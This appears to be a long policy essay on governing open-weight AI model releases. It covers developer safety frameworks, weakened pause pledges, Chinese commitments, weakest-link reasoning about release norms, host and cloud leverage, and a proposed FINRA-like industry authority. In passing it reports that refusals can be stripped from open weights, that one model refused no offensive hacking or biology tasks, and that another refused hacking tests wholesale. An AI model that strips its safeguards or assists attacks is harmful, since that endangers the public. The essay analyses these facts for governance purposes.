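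Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai staff have since helped write the three-zone framework for open-weight models, but that is a proposal for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to a limit for its next model.

### What the frameworks offer on open release

METR identifies nine common elements in the frameworks, and none is specifically about open release. But 11 of the 12 frameworks cover weight security. A company that promises to protect the weights of sufficiently dangerous models from theft presumably can't publish those weights either, so these frameworks may implicitly limit open release.

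In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would keep releasing models openly and would stop developing any model whose risk was critical and couldn't be reduced. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

A published framework may also lack the part that could stop a release. METR found no capability thresholds in Nvidia's or Cohere's framework, and no conditions for halting a deployment. A company can set its limits in terms of risk instead of capability, and Nvidia's framework does include conditions for halting development. But the missing deployment condition still matters, because Nvidia leads an alliance for open models and publishes large ones itself. xAI has thresholds, but it reserved the right to release a model anyway, because the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

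### Promises that companies rewrote

By mid-2026, some of the companies with the most developed frameworks had weakened them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

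The companies have a reasonable argument for conditional promises. A developer that pauses alone, like one that observes a waiting period alone, can lose business to rivals without making the public much safer. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company expects to abandon under pressure. But if every developer waits for the others to pause first, none will pause.

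A company can weaken its pledge without necessarily breaking the Seoul promise, because it writes its own thresholds and needs nobody's permission to change them. If its model is approaching a limit, it can raise the limit. Publication at least lets outsiders notice such changes, as the Institute's reviewers did. With open weights, they would have to notice before release, because the developer can't recall the weights afterward.

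All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose entry conditions evidently didn't prevent them from weakening their pledges.

### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The companies agreed to set up safety teams, have experts attack their models before each release or update, and tell the public about limitations and risks.

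Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese firms made a promise specifically about open source, to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The clause doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer could comply by testing a model with its refusals removed or by adding a warning to the model card. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, notes that the Chinese text also lacks Seoul's focus on red lines that a model must not cross.

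The Chinese promises may still matter more than their wording suggests. The alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry, and Singer notes that its recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Signatories might reasonably expect that what they promise voluntarily will later be required by law.

An updated version appeared in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that five more companies had joined the original 17 and that the organisers had published 43 common practices for keeping the commitments. The practices were fairly generic and gave little detail about individual companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says DeepSeek was absent from this second round, but Concordia AI's account implies that it was still a signatory.

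The state-run research institute that serves as the alliance's secretariat said it would promote the commitments through disclosure and testing, according to Secrss, a Chinese security news site. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute invited companies in 2026 to register for a new round of safety assessments. There still seems to be no public study that scores each signatory, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments, so outsiders can't tell which companies kept their word.

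### Do open-weight developers do worse?

The *AI Safety Index* offers the most recent comparison of open and closed developers. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table groups the companies by whether they had published the weights of the main model the Index examined. An overall score of 4.0 is an A.

| Developer | Main model's weights | Frontier Model Forum member | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
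|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Closed | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | Yes | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | Closed | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Closed | No | 0.65 | D- | D |
| Z.ai | Open | No | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Open | No | 0.87 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Open | No | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | Open | No | 0.33 | F | D- |

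The closed developers average 1.78 and the open ones 0.64. All four open developers failed on risk assessment, which covers the precautions that matter most for open weights: tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing before release.

The overall gap may have little to do with openness, though. The top four companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. xAI, the only closed developer outside it, scored 0.65, almost exactly the open developers' average. One company is too few to settle the matter, but the Index can't separate the effect of publishing weights from the effects of other differences between Forum members and the rest.

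Some of the Index's measures also suit closed companies better. Companies get credit for safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which no open-weight developer has achieved at scale. They also get credit for answering the Institute's own survey, which Z.ai alone did among the four open developers. The Institute campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. On current harms, which includes tests of the models themselves, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D-.

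The reviews of release documents by Casper and colleagues and by Paskov and colleagues support the failing grades for risk assessment more directly, because few open-weight developers reported the tests that open release calls for. This doesn't show that open-weight developers are less careful than closed developers, which have no reason to run some of these tests.

### Do consortium members do better?

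In Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored an average of 74%, and the ten other companies 41%. Some of the questions favour members, because taking part in the Forum counts as evidence of sharing information about risks. But this explains little of the gap, since without the four questions on information sharing, members would still average 73% and the others about 42%.

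Size and money are another possible explanation. The Forum's members include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford safety teams and people to write up their work. But Apple is just as rich and came last, while Nvidia scored only 50%. Apple had signed just five months before the scoring ended. It is also not mainly a model developer, so a company's line of business may matter as much as its wealth.

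The Forum's entry conditions also favour companies that already take some precautions. Members may therefore have been more careful before they joined, whereas the chemical companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than non-members before the programme began. All six members were among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, but most of its staff had left for Microsoft in 2024, so comparing it with the six members isn't a fair test of what membership adds.

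Regulation could explain part of the gap in the 2026 Index. The leading American developers were preparing for new legal duties in California and the European Union, and several expanded their frameworks as the deadlines approached. Chinese developers work under rules that focus more on reporting unlawful content to the authorities than on publishing a framework. This explanation works less well for the White House scores, which cover the period before California passed its law.

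Membership may still help, because staff may learn better methods by meeting their counterparts at other companies. No study appears to have isolated this effect.

### A comparison that could find out

Researchers could start with Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum in May 2024, almost a year after it began. They could score both companies, and similar companies that stayed out, before and after that date, using Wang and colleagues' questions except those that give points for membership. If the two joiners rose from 50% to 65% while the others rose from 40% to 50%, the estimated effect of membership would be 5 percentage points, which is the joiners' 15-point gain minus the 10 points the others gained without joining.

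Two companies are too few for a reliable answer, and they may have joined because they were already planning to improve. The AI Alliance would be a larger sample, with about 200 member organisations. Many developers publish on Hugging Face, which keeps a dated history of changes to each model card, so researchers could count the safety tests that companies reported before and after joining. The count probably wouldn't change much, since the Alliance doesn't require members to test anything before release.

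A consortium could get a much better answer by introducing a new rule in stages. If 40 member developers agreed to the outside-tester rule, the consortium could choose 20 by lot to start in January and have the rest start in July. Researchers would compare the two groups' releases during the first half of the year. The lottery would make large differences between the groups in developer size, legal duties or motives unlikely. The trial would measure the effect of the rule, not the effect of joining the consortium, but the rule's effect is more useful to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

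## Can a norm hold when some developers stay outside?

A consortium's rule would not cover developers that never joined, even if every member followed it. By 2026, some of these outsiders were publishing the most capable open-weight models. An attacker can download whichever model is most useful, so one outsider's release might make the members' rule ineffective.

### The lowest point in the wall

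Only some shared benefits survive a missing contributor. Hirshleifer (1983) analysed the different cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, and Varian illustrates them with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' total effort, a hard-working builder can make up for a lazy one. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest contributor, and raising the other sections achieves nothing. In the "best-shot" case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

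A shared set of safety tests is close to a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best version. Keeping a dangerous ability out of circulation depends more on the least restrictive developer, because one published model makes the ability available to anyone who can run it.

Free-riding is a milder problem in the weakest-link case. The builder of the lowest section can't leave the work to others, because nothing the others do will make up for it. Hirshleifer showed that effort should fall less far short of the ideal here than in the total-effort case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that free-riding was lowest with weakest-link goods and highest with best-shot ones.

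This encouraging result depends on the contributors having similar interests. In Varian's model, identical contributors can reach the ideal level without outside pressure. If they differ, the one that gains least relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and the others have no reason to exceed it. Larger groups do worse because they are more likely to include a very reluctant contributor. A developer that wins most of its customers through free downloads and expects little blame for misuse could easily be that contributor.

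### Ten developers and one dangerous ability

Suppose ten developers have each built a model with the same dangerous hacking ability, and each has a 90% chance of withholding its model. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten withhold is about 35% (0.9^10). If each has a 99% chance of withholding, that rises to about 90%.

Suppose seven of the ten developers form a consortium and each becomes 99% likely to hold back, while the three outsiders each stay at 90%. The chance that all ten hold back is then 68%. Even if the members complied perfectly, it would rise only to 73%. If one outsider is certain to publish, the chance is zero whatever the members do, which is why sceptics think a Western norm would be pointless without Chinese developers.

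Developers don't decide independently. The same alarming test result or regulator could persuade several of them to hold back. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that they all held back would be 90% rather than 35%.

A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it covers only whether anyone ever publishes, not how soon or how many developers do. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, a less extreme case in which everyone's contribution has some effect. A release norm probably belongs in this category, because a delay can be valuable even if it eventually ends.

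### How much time can members buy?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. They also need time to get those fixes to users. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

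| What researchers compared | How far open models trailed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, which would widen it from four months to nearly eight. But the private tests behind that estimate often run Chinese models through outside services that may make them perform worse.

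The gap may also be smaller for particular dangers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a September finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The developer competes with Z.ai, but AISI's estimate is not very different.

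Members can gain this time only if their models are ahead of the outsiders', and Western open-weight models mostly aren't. On Epoch AI's general index in May 2026, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 152 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b scored 141. However, gpt-oss was already nine months old. Tom's Hardware reports a similar gap on another index, where Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7 and Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9. If Nvidia had withheld Nemotron, attackers could have downloaded the stronger Chinese model instead.

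The companies whose restraint would gain the most time already keep their best models closed, partly because they sell access to them. A release norm would change little for these companies unless one of them planned to publish a leading model. Meta is the main possible exception, since it hadn't said in October whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder.

American chip controls might also lengthen the gap. On 16 November 2026, the US government restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify the end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The rule is too new for anyone to know how much it will slow Chinese developers.

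### What a leaky norm can still do

A norm that doesn't stop every release can still reduce the number of dangerous models. In the ten-developer example, an average of one developer publishes if all ten are 90% reliable. If seven of them become 99% reliable, the average falls to 0.37. Fewer releases also mean fewer occasions for the best open model to improve, and each improvement loosens any rule based on marginal risk.

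A norm that only some developers follow may not protect victims, because an attacker may need only one model. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. We can't tell whether the attack would have failed without that model.

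A norm can also influence outsiders through the courts. Varian shows that in a weakest-link case, making contributors pay for every failure doesn't generally produce the right level of care. Making them pay only if they fell below a set standard works better, and it gives everyone the same level to aim for. A court could treat a consortium's testing rule as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even if the developer being sued never joined.

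Chinese courts may be open to this kind of argument. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's top court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone doesn't make a provider liable. But a Chinese judge would presumably look to Chinese rules and industry commitments before considering those of an American consortium.

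Customers could act sooner, because each business could decide which models to use without waiting for the Open Secure AI Alliance. DoorDash, for example, belongs to the alliance and was one of three companies that the House investigators questioned about American firms' use of Chinese models. If businesses like DoorDash used only models with an outside test report, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to commission one.

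### Who is outside?

Whether a norm can hold when some developers stay outside depends on the consortium. OpenAI and Google are outside the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Mistral is outside the Frontier Model Forum. The most important outsiders for open weights are the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

Their published safety work is uneven. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and helped write a framework for open releases, but published no safety framework for the earlier GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

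The lack of a framework is probably the more serious failing, because users can strip refusals from any open-weight model. A framework could at least have specified what test result would have stopped Z.ai from publishing.

Western consortia offer Chinese developers little chance to take part. All the Frontier Model Forum's members are American. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance launched without Chinese members and had not invited Z.ai, even though Z.ai's model had helped Hugging Face contain a break-in. Z.ai is also on the US government's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, so American companies might hesitate to share technical work with it.

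A consortium could get around this by letting outsiders follow a norm without joining. It would publish the testing rule, accept reports from any qualified tester and list every model that passed. Chinese developers could then show they had complied, though they would still have no vote on the rule.

### American restrictions

In July 2026, American officials were considering ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, including regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had examined adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List. Tom's Hardware reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for intellectual property theft, saying officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. Jensen Huang,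 then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that American firms should be free to use Chinese models and that claims of backdoors were a misconception.

Congress has concentrated on government use. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two stricter proposals from October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from theirs. Neither had become law by mid-October, and private companies could still use Chinese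 models.

The House committees warn in their November report that these models are spreading through American business much as Huawei's network equipment did. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. The report's concerns about dependence and espionage are reasonable, but they are separate from whether a developer tested its model before release.

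Bans based on nationality can weaken a safety norm. A ban on Chinese models would exclude a developer that paid for thorough testing along with one that did none, while an untested American model would remain eligible. Chinese developers would then have less reason to comply with the norm. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking risks of some frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones.

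### China's export controls

The Chinese government can regulate these developers directly. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as using AI to write and modify malicious software autonomously. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

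China's draft export controls would treat open-source releases favourably. They would exempt technology that is already public, including models that people can already download, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The strictest category is narrower, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data.

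Companies had to start registering certain transfers at once, before the rules were final. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

Registration lets the government review a model before its weights are public, which is when a safety norm has to work. If officials required a test of the model with its refusals removed, they could bind the developers that Western consortia can't. But the first registrations went through quickly, which suggests a light review.

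The Chinese government also has strong reasons to let releases continue. President Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in July, and Trivium China (2026) attributes that support to the chance to get other countries using Chinese technology. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the government isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it could. The government could use that power to promote safety or as a bargaining tool in trade disputes.

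### What hosts could demand

Sites that host models can apply a norm to developers that would never join a consortium. Hugging Face could refuse to list a highly capable model until its developer posted a report on outside testing. It could also list the model with a prominent warning, or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. It could remove the files if serious problems appeared later.

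Hugging Face currently asks for much less. Some of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined had no safety information, so the platform evidently doesn't make developers provide it. It offers gating, but developers decide whether to use it. Hugging Face does sometimes intervene. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model that its creator had trained on posts from an abusive message board.

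Cloud providers have more control because they choose which models to offer as a service. When Microsoft added DeepSeek R1 to its catalogue in January 2025, it said it had first tested the model for safety and security. Other providers could require such tests for every model they offer. A provider that runs a model for its customers can also filter and monitor their requests, which restores some of the control the developer gave up.

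Very large models increase this leverage. Tunguz puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least eight high-end chips with 192 gigabytes each. Most businesses would rather rent access than buy and run such a machine.

The drawback is that hosts earn money or popularity from the models they would restrict. If only one host imposed a condition, developers could move to another. A joint policy would be harder to avoid, but competition law may limit what rival hosts can agree to. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face adds to the uncertainty. Tang reports that Huang, who had promised to keep the platform open, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November.

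### Mirrors, file-sharing and private machines

A developer doesn't need Hugging Face to publish a model. Mistral released its Mixtral model in December 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network, where users copy files directly from each other's computers. There is no central page for a host to remove. File sharing can also defeat gating. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, but someone soon put them on a file-sharing network.

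Alibaba also runs its own model host, ModelScope. If American hosts removed Chinese models, their developers could send users to ModelScope, and the American hosts would lose their chance to require tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNBC that the US government might stop American clouds from hosting Chinese models, according to The Next Web. Such a ban would have the same drawback.

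Warnings can also get lost when people rename a model or build it into another product without disclosing its origin, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes. A host that wanted its warning to follow every copy would need a rule for derived models, like the one in the Senate's defence bill, and a reliable way to recognise those models.

An attacker can also rent ordinary servers and load the weights privately, often without the provider knowing which model is running. The advantage of large hardware also fades over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

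Hosts have far more influence over businesses than over criminals. A bank is unlikely to install a model from a file-sharing network, so a developer that wants banks as customers has a reason to meet the hosts' conditions. If those conditions include a test before release, the developer may find a danger before criminals can download the model.

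## Could an industry authority punish violations?

A host can refuse to list a model, but it can't fine the developer or stop it from publishing elsewhere. American stockbrokers answer to a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine a firm or put it out of business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a similar body for AI. However, FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, and companies can't give themselves that power.

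### What the Standards Authority would do

According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, the three companies were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies on 12 September 2026 to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information reported that it was due by early 2027, and it apparently had not launched by early December.

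According to 李's Chinese-language account of the plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and accredit independent auditors. Clarifying those promises could be quite useful, because many of the pledges companies made to the White House in 2023 were too vague to check.

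The working group has not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some group members doubt it has the resources to keep up. The group has considered well-known outsiders for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. It has not yet approached everyone on its list.

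Stan points out that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. It could therefore have precise rules, costly tests and competent auditors, and still have no way to punish a member that ignored them all. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new body.

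### How the plan lost its federal overseer

The companies first wanted the government to oversee the authority. They had recently experienced government oversight without clear rules. In June 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) complained that officials were regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

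That summer, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that all three wanted outside testing before release, and a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

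Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, based his plan on FINRA. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. The body would have power over unwilling developers only in the later stage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal inside the administration for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA.

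*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that officials were meanwhile negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. The talks followed an order President Trump had issued in June. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the resulting framework at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that under the framework, a developer can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the model in a secure environment and logs who uses it, and the developer's own staff may lose some of their access during the review.

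The administration chose not to publish the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, which apparently leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry American officials most. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risks".

The White House also drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. 李 says the order failed because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, while Stan reports that it lacked support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

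On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

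### Would closed developers write rules for open rivals?

Meta resisted the executive order, and Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the three companies' standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But Meta signed the September accord, so Zuckerberg seems to object less to voluntary audits than to a body led by Meta's competitors.

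Other developers share this concern. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said "the dispute is over who writes them", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google and OpenAI have published open-weight models, but all three founders sell access to closed ones. They could easily write a rule that sounds neutral but that only closed developers can follow. For example, a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model within 24 hours would effectively ban open weights. A requirement to monitor users would do the same.

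Common rules need not favour either open or closed developers. An authority could set one limit on how much help a model may give an attacker, and test each model in the form attackers would get. Closed models would be tested with their filters and account checks in place, and open models with their refusals removed. More open models than closed ones would fail, but only because the safeguards on downloaded weights are easier to remove. Closed developers would have other burdens, such as protecting their weights from theft for years.

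A rule that burdens some developers more than others is therefore not necessarily unfair. A better test is whether the rule limits a danger or prescribes a method that only some developers can use. The open developers would also need enough votes to challenge the limit the founders chose.

Open developers may not get votes at the start. 李 reports that the working group doesn't currently plan to include Meta and many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. Their models could still come under the authority's standards later if those models became capable enough. By then, the founders might already have decided how to measure capability and where to set the threshold.

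Exclusion can also hurt sales. Some people told Nolan that the August framework could push customers towards closed models that look government-approved. So an open developer may lose business whether it is inside or outside the scheme, which is a good reason to let it apply for the same review.

Funding could also favour the founders. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, because testing requires expensive staff and computing. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that AI companies fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but not the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This division is sensible because donating a tool gives a company less influence than a seat on the committee that sets the threshold.

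### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its member firms. But federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA, so a broker that dislikes the rules can't simply leave and keep trading for the public.

FINRA can demand a firm's records and question its staff. It can also fine, suspend, or expel a firm, or bar an individual from working for any member firm. In 2021 it fined the brokerage app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest. Firms pay such fines because they cannot stay in business without FINRA membership.

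The SEC supervises FINRA closely. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can change the rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also discipline FINRA if it fails to enforce its own rules.

| Feature | FINRA | A voluntary AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it | A developer can stay out or leave |
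| Fines | A firm must pay or risk its right to trade | Only what members accept by contract |
| Expulsion | Usually ends a firm's business with the public | The developer can go on publishing models |
| Rules | The SEC approves most changes | Members decide |
| Appeals | The SEC, then the federal courts | Whatever the members set up, then an ordinary lawsuit |
| If the body is lax | The SEC can step in | No regulator has a duty to act |

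A voluntary authority would lack every feature in the FINRA column. It could write fines into its membership contract, but a member facing a large fine could resign. That member might still owe what it had already agreed to pay. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the AI authority is unlikely to get equivalent oversight. The nuclear industry's inspectors manage without fines, but a regulator backs them too.

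This supervision has not prevented serious problems. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that trading firms had gained undue influence over the organization. The SEC then required substantial independent representation in the organization's governance. Today, public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it replace its public majority with a board on which industry members outnumber public members by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest permitted board would have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive. FINRA argues that selling Nasdaq in 2006 removed the original conflict of interest, and that its professional staff and SEC oversight protect its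 independence. An AI authority without a supervisor couldn't cite such oversight to justify an industry majority.

The Constitution also limits how closely Congress could copy FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought letting a private body put a firm out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a later paper by Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, on whether an AI version could survive such challenges. If a law made membership a condition of releasing models, a government agency would probably have to review expulsions before they took effect.

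Stock exchanges could also set private rules under government supervision. In December 2026, the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that would require a yearly independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). An exchange can normally impose such rules only on companies listed there, so an AI company that disliked the rules could choose another exchange.

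### Why members prefer weak enforcement

Members of a self-regulating body can profit from weak enforcement even if none of them cheats. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) shows why, using a mathematical model based on financial markets.

In the model, customers hire agents, such as brokers, and can't fully see the results, so an agent can lie and keep some of the customer's money. A self-regulatory body decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose, aiming to make its members as well off as possible. The agents then compete for customers under those rules.

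Stricter enforcement can reduce brokers' profits, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a broker could steal $100 from a customer but would lose its fee if investigators caught it. If they catch half of all cheats, the fee must be at least $200 to deter cheating, because a 50% chance of losing $200 cancels out the $100 gain. If they catch 80%, a fee of $125 is enough. If the service costs $50 to provide, a broker charging the minimum fee makes a profit of $150 under the weaker enforcement and $75 under the stricter.

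Competition doesn't remove the extra profit. Under the weaker enforcement, a rival could offer to work for $120, but customers would stay away because they would realise that it had more to gain by cheating. The brokers as a group therefore prefer fewer investigations, until the fees drive too many customers out of the market. DeMarzo and colleagues find that the body investigates less often than customers would like.

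The result changes if the government might run its own investigations. Suppose it would take over and catch 80% of cheats unless the body caught at least 70%. At 70%, the lowest fee that keeps brokers honest is about $143, which leaves a profit of $93. This is less than $150 but more than the $75 brokers would make under the government, so the body raises its detection rate to 70% and no higher. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude more generally that the threat of government investigations makes the body enforce its rules just enough to keep the government out.

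The government may never have to carry out its threat, but the threat has to be believable. In 2026, some of the American government's threats had the opposite aim. Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. An authority that wanted to satisfy the White House might then have a reason not to delay releases.

DeMarzo and colleagues' model fits AI imperfectly. Members of an AI authority would gain from weak enforcement mainly by saving time and testing costs. A customer cheated by a broker can go elsewhere, but the people harmed by an open-weight model are often not its users, which also weakens Lerner and Tirole's account of certifiers. The pressure to enforce weakly could therefore be stronger than in DeMarzo and colleagues' model. On the other hand, they assume that the industry body cares only about its members'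 profits, but some people at AI companies sincerely want strict rules.

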